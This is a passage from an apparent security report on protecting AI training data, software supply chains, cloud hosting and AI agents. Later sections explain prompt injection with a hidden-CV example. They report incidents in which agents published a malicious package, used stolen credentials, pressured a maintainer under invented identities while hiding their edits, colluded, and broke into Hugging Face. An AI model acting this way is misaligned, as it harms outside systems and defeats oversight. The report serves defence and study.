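Waiting before using a snapshot of a site that anyone can edit gives its editors time to catch bad edits. On English Wikipedia, holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share caught in time from 50% to 90%. A developer can get much of this benefit by taking an older snapshot and removing any edit that editors later reversed, though the text will be slightly out of date.

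Each example also needs a record of its origin, date, hash, delivery batch and the user account of the worker who wrote it. If a supplier reports a breach, the developer can then find and remove that supplier's examples. These records are easiest to lose when a program merges duplicates or rewrites text, so such programs have to attach the records to their output. Banerjee and Aarne call for such auditable records, but they consider data auditing seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get it funded.

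### Limits on each source and filtering

A developer may limit how much of the training data any single source can supply. If the limit is meant to stop poisoning, it has to be a number of documents rather than a percentage. In a dataset of 260 million documents, even a 0.1% limit would let one source supply 260,000, about a thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model.

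With a limit of 50 documents per website, an attacker would need five websites to place 250. Domains are cheap, so the limit adds only a little to the attacker's costs. Applying it to every site would also remove most of what is useful on large, reputable ones. It makes more sense to limit only unfamiliar sites and those that were recently sold. Public ownership records often include the date a domain was last bought, so a program can drop pages that changed after a sale.

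Filters that remove text unlike ordinary writing would probably catch long runs of random words like those in the gibberish experiment, though they would also discard some unusual but legitimate text. Fluent poisoned text is harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model to give chosen answers that never appear in the training data, so searching the data for those answers would find nothing.

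### Checking the labellers' work

For tasks with a definite answer, a developer can give the same item to three workers and accept the majority's choice. If 2% of workers are secretly working together to give the same false answer, and the firm assigns tasks at random, the chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

A single worker gives a false label 2% of the time. Taking the majority label from three workers lowers that rate but triples the wages. The benefit shrinks quickly if one person controls many accounts. If dishonest people control 20% of the accounts, the majority label is false about 10% of the time. Labelling firms therefore need to look for accounts that share devices, payment details or working patterns.

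Voting doesn't work for written examples, because two experts can give different good answers. A second expert has to read each example, preferably without knowing who wrote it. For the most sensitive data, that reviewer should come from another firm or from the developer's own staff, so that a single compromised supplier can't both write and approve an example.

Hidden check items are tasks whose correct answer the developer already knows. They are cheap and good at exposing careless workers. If 50 of a worker's 1,000 tasks are checks, a worker who gets 10% of tasks wrong has only about a 0.5% chance of passing all 50. A saboteur who spoils ten tasks at random has about a 60% chance of avoiding every check, and a single failure would look like an honest mistake. A saboteur who spoils only tasks that mention a certain company won't fail any checks unless some of them mention it too. The developer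 should therefore write checks about subjects an attacker is likely to choose, and replace them often because workers share answers.

### Contract terms for data suppliers

A contract can't stop a breach, but it can limit what the supplier holds and how long the client stays unaware.

| Subject | What the contract should require | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Workers use the client's platform, and the supplier keeps no copy of the data | The client has to run the platform and secure the workers' accounts |
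| People | Identity checks, named staff for sensitive projects, consent before the supplier subcontracts | Slower recruitment and higher fees |
| Software | A current list of the packages used on the client's work | The supplier may not know everything it has installed |
| Notice | A warning within a day or two of a suspected breach, even if it turns out to be false | More false alarms, and a supplier may still delay |
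| Evidence | Logs kept for a fixed period, and a right for the client's investigators to see them | Other clients' secrets may be in the same logs |
| End of contract | Return or proven deletion of data, including if the supplier closes | Nobody can fully prove deletion |

Mercor's account of its breach supports the first term, since customers who used their own platforms had less to lose. A client with its own platform still has to restrict any access it gives a supplier. In October 2026 someone misused the internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the coding company Cursor says that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Credentials left in those records led to a tampered software extension. Uber says an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials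 to read driving-licence data without setting off its alerts. David recommends sending suppliers as little data as possible, limiting what each key opens and where it works, and practising how to cut a supplier off quickly.

The notice term has to be specific because a supplier's investigation can take months. Mercor said it was in direct contact with its customers throughout, but it was still notifying affected experts in late June, three months after the attack. A client needs to cancel the supplier's credentials and set aside recent deliveries before the investigation is finished.

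Developers also tend to forget that a supplier may close. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, a labelling firm that once worked for both companies, is liquidating its assets and has blamed lawsuits. When a firm closes, the people who knew where it kept each client's files may leave before anyone deletes those files, and a client entitled to compensation will recover little from a company with no money. It is safer to have the supplier delete its copy after each delivery and confirm this in writing, while its staff can still answer questions.

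## Controlling software, build systems and hosting

For a few hours in March 2026, the newest versions of the LiteLLM package contained malware. A company could become a victim, as Mercor did, through its machines' routine download of the latest version. Few companies can read all the code they install, but they can control which versions reach their machines and limit what a malicious one could steal. Companies that publish software also have to stop anyone else from publishing in their name.

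### How one package reaches thousands of systems

LiteLLM gets about 23 million downloads a week, according to a count by the security firm Socket reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Many developers get it without choosing it, because other AI tools install it as a dependency. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* names five such projects, including MLflow and CrewAI, that had to steer users away from the malicious versions in March. Build machines often reinstall every package for each job, so one team can account for hundreds of downloads a week.

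A tool like this also holds a key for each AI provider it forwards requests to, and it often runs on a machine that stores cloud and database credentials. A thief can use stolen provider keys to run expensive models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The malware in the October attack on LiteLLM tried to read the database where the tool stores provider keys, and looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude.

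Trend Micro found that the March campaign didn't specifically target AI infrastructure, but reached LiteLLM through a security tool that thousands of other projects also used.

### March: through a security scanner

Trivy is an open-source program that searches software for known vulnerabilities. It has to read a project's files and settings, and many projects run it in the same environment as their publishing credentials. In late February 2026 someone exploited a badly configured job in Trivy's own build pipeline and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. It didn't replace them all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

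On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. Projects that used the same version label as before now received malicious code. The genuine scan then ran and gave normal results, so nothing looked wrong.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy automatically, and the malicious scanner took the tokens that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Its malware ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine would set off the malware, even if it didn't use LiteLLM. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM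 Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports about 102,000 downloads of the second version and 17,000 of the first.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware by accident. He was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the system crashed. Trend Micro thinks that without this bug, the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

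In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, Help Net Security reported. CloudSEK, another security company, counted close to 2,500 organisations with exposed data. It stressed that these exposures were not confirmed breaches, since a company may have cancelled a leaked key before anyone used it. A large share of the files don't identify their owner, so some victims may still not know that the archive contains their credentials.

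### How long the March versions were available

Published figures for how long the malicious versions were on PyPI range from about 40 minutes to about three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocks further downloads. Trend Micro gives about three hours.

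PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. Its download count also fits the longer period better. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute:

Expected installations in 40 minutes: 40 × 1,700 = 68,000

Recorded downloads of the malicious versions: more than 119,000

Even if every installation during those 40 minutes had fetched malware, the total would have been far too low. The rate is a weekly average, so a busy hour could have raised the total, but probably not by enough. Trend Micro seems to have rounded PyPI's figure to three hours, and LiteLLM seems to have added a safety margin when it set its 16:00 limit.

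The difference matters to anyone checking whether they installed the malware. LiteLLM's page offered scripts for searching a company's build records, but by default they only covered records up to 12:44 UTC. If PyPI counted from the first upload, the malicious versions were available until about 13:11, and the scripts would have missed the last 27 minutes. When reports conflict, a company should search the longest period any of them gives.

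### October: through a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. It switched to short-lived publishing tokens, signed its container images (packaged copies of the software with everything needed to run it), and let only an account tied to one laptop in its office publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. An attacker got past these safeguards in October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence from the company's own investigation:

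1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal systems, which ran AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter that system and copied the GitHub token that its agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository.
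3. That evening the attacker used this access to run two build jobs that captured the tokens of two more engineers, and deleted the records of both jobs within minutes.
4. In the week of 21 October LiteLLM wanted to release fixes more often, so it temporarily dropped the office-laptop rule. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release.
5. On the morning of 21 October the attacker switched off the protections on LiteLLM's code and pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, called Berri-AI instead of BerriAI.
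6. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. The attacker then deleted the pipeline's records through a third engineer's account.

PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23, after 104 minutes. The security firm Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). At Socket's weekly rate, users would have installed LiteLLM about 237,000 times in that period, so roughly a fifth of installations fetched the malware. PyPI estimated the share at 40% to 50% for March. More users may have pinned LiteLLM to a specific version by October, but the two estimates use different data, so they are only roughly comparable. About four and a half hours after the malware sent its first credentials, the attacker began testing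 stolen cloud keys to see which AI models the keys could be used to run.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM believed that the tokens had come from the logs of an internal server, where the coding tool Claude Code had sometimes left them. Two days later, LiteLLM (2026) published the account above and said that some of its earlier statements were inaccurate or incomplete. Some news reports still give the original explanation.

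One person controlled both accounts that approved the release. Two-person approval is vulnerable to this when the same compromise can reach both approvers. Requiring the office laptop would have been a better barrier, because a stolen token can't operate a machine in a locked office. But the attacker had an owner's permissions and had already switched off other protections, so they might have been able to remove the laptop rule too.

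### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record names the platform that built a package, the source repository it used and the automated job that ran, and it carries a signature. It should expose a package that someone uploaded directly to the registry, as the attackers did with LiteLLM in March. In May 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through packages that carried valid records. (A worm is malware that spreads by itself, in this case by using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of more packages.)

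The attack began on 11 May with TanStack, a family of tools for building websites in JavaScript. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The worm then infected more than 170 packages on npm, including some from the French AI developer Mistral, and one version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but wasn't affected, because it sends its requests directly and doesn't install Mistral's package. A company that replaces a dependency with a few lines of its own code no longer relies on whoever controls that dependency.

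Several reports described the infected TanStack packages as meeting Build Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a published scale for how well a build system protects what it produces. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the scale, disputes this. It accepts that the records were genuine, but says the system that made them met only Level 2. It describes the attack in three steps:

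1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository. A badly configured job ran the proposed code with the permissions of the real repository.
2. This code placed altered files in a cache, where the build system keeps downloaded dependencies for later jobs.
3. TanStack's genuine release job loaded the cache and with it the attacker's code, which copied the job's short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish.

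The records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and the build platform, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the malware. Such a record proves where a build took place and which source it was given, but it can't show that nobody interfered during the build.

At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the record. This stops an impostor who registers a similar package name, because the impostor can't produce a record from the real repository. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that none can alter a cache another build uses or reach the keys that sign the records. SLSA argues that a Level 3 system would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in showing that its highest level works, but its requirements do rule out the second and third steps. SLSA also concedes that its levels don't cover the configuration mistake in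 the first step, and that attackers can exploit the same mistake in other ways, such as stealing publishing credentials.

Checking provenance would have been more useful against the October attack on LiteLLM. The build record for the malicious container image listed the source as Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. An engineer could easily have missed the hyphen, but a program that checked for the exact name would have rejected the image. Checking only for a valid signature would not have stopped the attack, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the image.

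Two further checks don't depend on the publisher's build system. A separate organisation can rebuild the package from the public source on its own machines and compare the result with the published version. LiteLLM's official source for version 1.107.0 didn't contain the malware, so this comparison would have shown a difference. The comparison works best when the same source always produces the same file, which many projects can't yet guarantee. The publisher can also set an alarm for releases that come from failed jobs. Both TanStack jobs that published malware ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that such an alarm would have exposed the attack within minutes.

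### Two attacks that lasted minutes

Tensorlake is a service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. On 8 October 2026, researchers found malware in the npm package that developers install to use it, about 11 minutes after publication. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that Tensorlake's isolation gave no protection, because the malware ran during installation, on the developer's computer or build machine. A company that isolates its AI agents can still lose its credentials through the package that connects to the isolated environment.

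On 17 November attackers published a malicious version of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attackers uploaded another version, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). Blocking the first version had not ended the attackers' ability to publish, and nobody has explained how they gained it. TechRadar reported no statement from Microsoft.

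Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that this malware also requested new tokens from cloud services, though it is unclear whether any service issued them. A build machine with no stored password may still have permission to request temporary access to the company's cloud account, and malware on that machine can make the same request.

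### Exact versions and an internal mirror

The first control is to install only versions that someone has chosen. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A list of version numbers alone is weaker because it can't be used to detect a file that changed while its version number stayed the same.

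Many LiteLLM users weren't affected in March because they ran the official container image, which used fixed software versions. Teams should also use fixed versions of the tools in their build pipelines, which they often forget to do. A version label on GitHub can later point to different code, as Trivy's did, so the pipeline should refer to each tool by its commit identifier. Container image labels can change too. On 21 October the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both delivered LiteLLM's malicious image, so customers should refer to an image by its hash.

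A lock file delays the decision about a new version until someone updates the file. If an engineer had updated it at noon UTC on 21 October, the file would have recorded the malicious version and its matching hash, and every later build would have accepted that version.

An internal mirror is the company's own store of approved packages. Laptops and build machines install from the mirror and can't reach the public registry, so an engineer who forgets to use a lock file still gets an approved version. The mirror also records which machines installed each package, saving days of searching after an attack. Someone has to approve additions quickly, or staff will look for ways around the mirror. A mirror that automatically copies each new version from the public registry will pass on any malware within minutes.

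### Waiting before installing a new version

Installers and mirrors can both refuse packages that are less than, say, 24 hours old. This delay protects a company from malware that the registry removes within that time.

| Malicious release | Time on PyPI | With a 1-hour wait | With a 2-hour wait | With a 24-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 152 minutes | Exposed | Exposed | Avoided |
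| LiteLLM, October | 104 minutes | Exposed | Avoided | Avoided |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

Suppose a build runs at noon UTC on 21 October. It installs LiteLLM 1.107.0 unless a 24-hour wait applies to new releases, in which case it installs the newest version that is at least a day old. By the time 1.107.0 is a day old, PyPI has been blocking it for more than 22 hours.

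A three-hour wait would also have avoided all four releases. It would have avoided the malicious axios versions by only six minutes, because they lasted 174 minutes. A full day allows for a slower response, such as at a weekend. PyPI uses three days in its examples. The installer should count from the registry's upload time, because an attacker can put any date inside a package. TeamPCP, for example, gave one of its malicious packages internal dates from 1985.

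The wait has to cover every source the company uses, because a rule in the Python installer doesn't protect a machine that downloads a container image. The malicious LiteLLM images were still available from Docker's registry at 14:20 UTC on 21 October, almost an hour after PyPI had quarantined the package.

Waiting also postpones urgent fixes. When a project publishes a fix for a serious vulnerability, attackers can compare the old and new code, find the flaw, and use it against companies that haven't updated. Some update tools, including Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security fixes by default. An engineer who skips the wait manually should first check that the vulnerability appears in a public database or an announcement outside the package's own page, since an attacker can call any release urgent.

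A company that waits to install new releases relies on someone else to find the malware. McMahon found the March versions because his computer had installed one that day. If everyone had waited, the bug that gave the malware away would not have crashed anything until the next day. Waiting harms detection less when researchers examine new releases without being asked. In October a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the LiteLLM malware 27 minutes after it appeared. PyPI took another 77 minutes to quarantine it, so faster handling of reports would have protected people who didn't wait.

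Well-hidden malware can go unnoticed for longer than a company can practically wait to install a new release. The XZ Utils backdoor was public for about a month before Andres Freund noticed it. A company that waits a day still has to assume it will sometimes install something malicious, and prepare its machines for that.

### Short-lived credentials

Malware can steal only what it can reach, and a stolen token that expires within an hour can't be used days later. In March, up to five days passed between the Trivy attack and the attackers' use of LiteLLM's publishing tokens. LiteLLM's master key worked for 136 days after its publication in May.

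PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system in which the build pipeline requests a new short-lived token for each release, so no permanent token exists. Mini Shai-Hulud got past this kind of protection by using the token immediately, inside the job that had requested it. Each token should therefore also have narrow permissions. An agent that proposes code changes needs its own account that can do only that. LiteLLM's agents instead used a token that could change every repository the company had.

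Permission to request new tokens should also be limited. A job that runs tests should not be able to request cloud access, and only the release job should be able to request a publishing token.

### Isolated builds

A build job should run on a fresh machine that is deleted afterwards, so that malware from one job can't stay on the machine and infect the next. The company should also separate jobs by the access they need. One job can download dependencies and scan the code without holding any credentials. A second job, on another machine, can then publish the finished file without running any outside tools. The malicious version of Trivy would then have had no publishing token to steal.

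Shared caches can undo the separation, as they did at TanStack. A job that runs code from strangers must not be able to write to a cache that the release job reads. The simplest solution is to give the release job no shared cache. It will then take longer, perhaps by several minutes, which matters little for a job that runs once a day.

Researchers' machines are harder to isolate because researchers constantly install new tools and often need large datasets and powerful chips at the same time. A company can let them try unfamiliar packages on machines that have no access to important weights, and require approved versions on the clusters where it trains models for release.

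### Blocked outgoing traffic

Malware that finds credentials still has to send them somewhere. The March malware sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own, which the attackers had registered a day earlier. The October malware used another lookalike address, and the agent-framework malware used a public service for receiving web requests. A build machine that could connect only to a short list of approved addresses would have blocked all of this traffic.

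A list of forbidden addresses works less well, because attackers can register new ones in minutes. The Tensorlake malware could look up its server's current address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, which let the attackers move to a new server without publishing another package.

An approved service can also carry stolen data, as Hugging Face did in the campaign that JFrog investigated. GitHub poses the same risk on build machines, most of which need access to it. The October LiteLLM malware checked a file on GitHub for instructions. Companies can reduce this risk by fetching code through the internal mirror or by blocking uploads. Maintaining the list of approved addresses takes work, because a new tool will fail until someone adds the ones it needs. It makes sense to start with the machines that hold publishing credentials or model weights.

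### Separate approval for releases

A company that publishes software or models also has to stop attackers from using its release pipeline to attack its customers. Approving a release should require something that a stolen token can't provide, such as a touch on a hardware key or access to a particular machine in an office. LiteLLM had such a rule but dropped it to release more often. It could have kept the rule and still released more often by giving hardware keys to several more approvers.

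The approval rule also needs protection against changes by the people it governs. If one owner account can switch off every safeguard, an attacker needs only that account. The release system can require a second owner's hardware key before anyone changes the rules, and block all releases for a day after a change. The one-day block alone would have stopped the malware release on 21 October, because the attacker started changing the protections at 10:08 UTC and published 91 minutes later. An alarm might also have worked, but only if someone had been awake to answer it at about three in the morning in California.

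The person approving a release needs to see the source repository, the job and the hash of the finished file. If the prompt shows only "Release version 1.107.0?", the approver has no way to notice that the code comes from somewhere else.

### Verifying a cloud provider's machines

A company that controls all its software may still run it on someone else's computers. The provider's administrators can normally read those computers' memory with enough effort, and that memory holds the model's weights while the model is running. Confidential computing reduces this risk by encrypting the memory with keys that stay inside the processor. In 2024 RAND recommended it for protecting model weights during use.

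The customer still needs evidence that the provider has switched the protection on. Hardware attestation supplies it through a report signed by the chip itself:

1. The customer prepares the software that will run the model and computes its expected measurement, a hash of everything that loads at startup.
2. The customer sends the cloud machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
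3. The processor produces a report containing the number, the measurement of the software that actually started, and the versions of its own firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip). It signs the report with a key that depends on a secret placed in the chip during manufacture.
4. The customer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.
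5. If everything matches, the customer's key server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this protected environment can read.

AI models mostly run on separate accelerator chips, so those chips need their own protection and their own report. If the customer checks only the main processor, the weights could pass to an accelerator whose memory is readable. The customer should also run the verification and the key server outside the provider's control, because a check run by the provider's service still requires the customer to trust the provider.

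### What the customer must still trust

| Question | What attestation can verify | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | The signature leads back to the manufacturer | The manufacturer has kept its keys safe and built no hidden access into the design |
| What software is running? | The measurement at startup matches the approved version | The approved version is safe, and nothing harmful has entered since startup |
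| Can the provider's staff read the memory? | Encryption is on and debugging access is off | The encryption has no flaw, and nobody has tampered with the machine |
| Will the service keep running? | Nothing | The provider |

Attestation has the same limit as a provenance record. If the approved software contains a malicious package, the chip will measure it and the report will still match. Software that installs an update after startup may not appear in the measurement. So the customer needs the earlier controls even on a perfectly protected machine.

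Physical access is the main weakness on the provider's side. In 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can forge an attestation report for a machine that has no protection. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop such attacks. A customer who worries about a provider's staff should ask who can enter its server rooms, whether those people work in pairs, and who handles machines sent out for repair.

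A company that buys its own chips takes over these duties. It can buy from the manufacturer or an authorised seller, compare serial numbers on delivery, and check each chip's attestation before connecting it to the network. These steps can expose a counterfeit chip or altered firmware, but few customers could find a malicious change in the circuits. This risk matters mainly to developers who expect attacks from capable states, since weaker attackers rarely have the access needed to make such a change.

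An attestation report cannot prevent a provider from closing an account, having a power outage or obeying an order from its government. A developer can prepare by keeping an encrypted copy of its weights with a second provider, but it then has to protect that copy and trust the second provider too.

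## Limiting AI agents that hold staff-level access

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts and other software. Even when a company has checked its packages, builds and hosting, an agent with broad access may do something nobody asked for. The company therefore has to limit each agent's access, as it does for employees.

### How an agent gets an employee's access

An engineer who installs a coding agent on a laptop usually runs it under their own account. The agent can read every file the engineer can, including saved tokens, and other systems record its actions as the engineer's. Connecting it to email, chat and the company's code makes it more useful, but few people remember to disconnect it. Agents on servers may share one powerful account, like the LiteLLM agents, whose token let them change every repository the company had.

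AI developers often give agents even more access. Delaney and colleagues point out that models used inside these companies often have access to training systems, safety tests, weights and security controls. These models are usually also more capable than publicly available ones, and outsiders have had less chance to test them.

An outsider can deceive an AI agent with staff-level access into working for them. The agent can also misuse its access with no outsider involved, or attack software and people that other organisations depend on.

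### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment in code. An ordinary program can keep its commands separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives the user's request, the web page and tool results as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which instructions it should follow. Training a model to prefer its user's instructions makes the attack less likely to work, but doesn't rule it out.

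Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to summarise fifty CVs. One contains an instruction in white type for any AI assistant to email the company's salary spreadsheet to the candidate. The recruiter can't see the instruction, but the agent reads it. If the agent can open the spreadsheet and send email, that one CV may be enough to cause a leak. Removing either permission prevents the leak even if the agent is fooled.

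Text can mislead an agent even when it is in plain view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security test at the company in July 2026 in which one agent wrote that it should not harm a real outside system, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had approved anything. An agent needs a fixed way to ask its user for permission, and should not accept permission from any other source.

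### Malicious add-ons

A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra functions, such as searching a database, along with a written description of each one. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. A malicious tool server or skill can do harm through its code, as any software package can, or through its text, which the agent may follow as if it came from the user. A malware scanner that checks only code will miss harmful instructions in the text.

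Coding assistants also read configuration files that come with a project, and these can contain instructions or commands. Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that infected TanStack's packages in May 2026, and a second worm, Miasma, exploited such files for assistants including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. SC Media, summarising a review by the OWASP Generative AI Security Project, reports that the packages infected by Mini Shai-Hulud had over 518 million downloads in total. Mini Shai-Hulud also compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a small number of credentials. Miasma put backdoors in 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

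These figures measure the worms' overall reach. They don't show how many coding assistants ran the attackers' commands, and most of the downloads may have been clean versions.

### Treating a misaligned model as an insider

A model is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the US government's definition of insider risk to such models. The definition requires authorised access and an action that harms security, "wittingly or unwittingly". It doesn't require malice, so an agency can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions.

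They then match behaviour from laboratory experiments to the government's categories. A model that secretly reports its user to a journalist has leaked information, and one that tampers with its assigned work has committed sabotage. A model copying its own weights elsewhere could count as theft, while exposing a classified document by mistake would be a "spill". They also list gaining extra permissions covertly and lying to overseers, because these make the other harms worse or harder to detect.

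Most of the American rules that Pistillo and colleagues examined refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing insider-threat programmes may not cover models. More than 1.3 million people have used the US military's GenAI.mil service, and other models run on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under hostile conditions that resemble their actual work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if a model gets past both. They accept that a model which misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do so in use. The gap in the rules is smaller in Europe. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already counts sabotage by models as an insider threat.

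Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. Limits on access do work on both, because a locked repository keeps out agents as well as people. Monitoring may work better on agents than on staff, since a company can record every command an agent runs and the reasoning it writes before acting.

Staff vetting doesn't carry over to AI agents, because an agent has no former employers, debts or outside jobs to check. The threat of dismissal or prison is also unlikely to deter it. Good work by one version of a model is weak evidence of how the next will behave, and the next may replace it overnight. Delaney and colleagues suggest other evidence of motive, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave and logs of past misbehaviour.

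Unlike vetting, testing lets a developer put a model in the same situation hundreds of times. After one of Anthropic's research models broke into a real company's systems during an exercise, it recognised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that exercise, it kept attacking in most runs, so a single good decision by an agent is a poor reason to trust it with more access.

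Running many copies of one model causes a different problem, because they all share its flaws. An employer with 5,000 staff can expect most of them to be honest, but a company running 5,000 copies of a model depends on that one model being trustworthy. If each copy does one task a day and one task in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, the company can expect five serious failures every day. The same injected text may also deceive every copy, so a second copy is a bad choice for two-person approval. Even a separate AI monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed its worst incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that the systems under attack were simulated.

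But copies don't all behave alike. In OpenAI's July test, some agents called what the others were doing unethical and refused to join in, but this did not stop the others.

### The package that Mythos 5 published

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did. In the practice company's files, the model found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI.

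The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the model never connected to the 15 systems and had no information about them. They fetched the package as part of their normal operation. Limiting which systems an agent can log in to would therefore not have protected them, and someone would have had to stop the agent from publishing the package.

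In July Anthropic described the incident as closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that view in September, after rerunning parts of the exercise with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's recklessness and its bias towards reading evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no sign that the model had goals beyond the exercise.

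In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### The agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In its incident report, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

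In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The method resembles the pressure on Lasse Collin over XZ Utils, but that campaign took months and this one took at most four days.

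Agents in the exercise also tried prompt injection themselves, by planting instructions where other AI systems might read and obey them. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the task also made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent behaved similarly in some runs with the right instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

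### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. Greenblatt, who studied the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used an unauthorised message board. OpenAI says the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work.

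According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. None of these actions improved the agents' scores.

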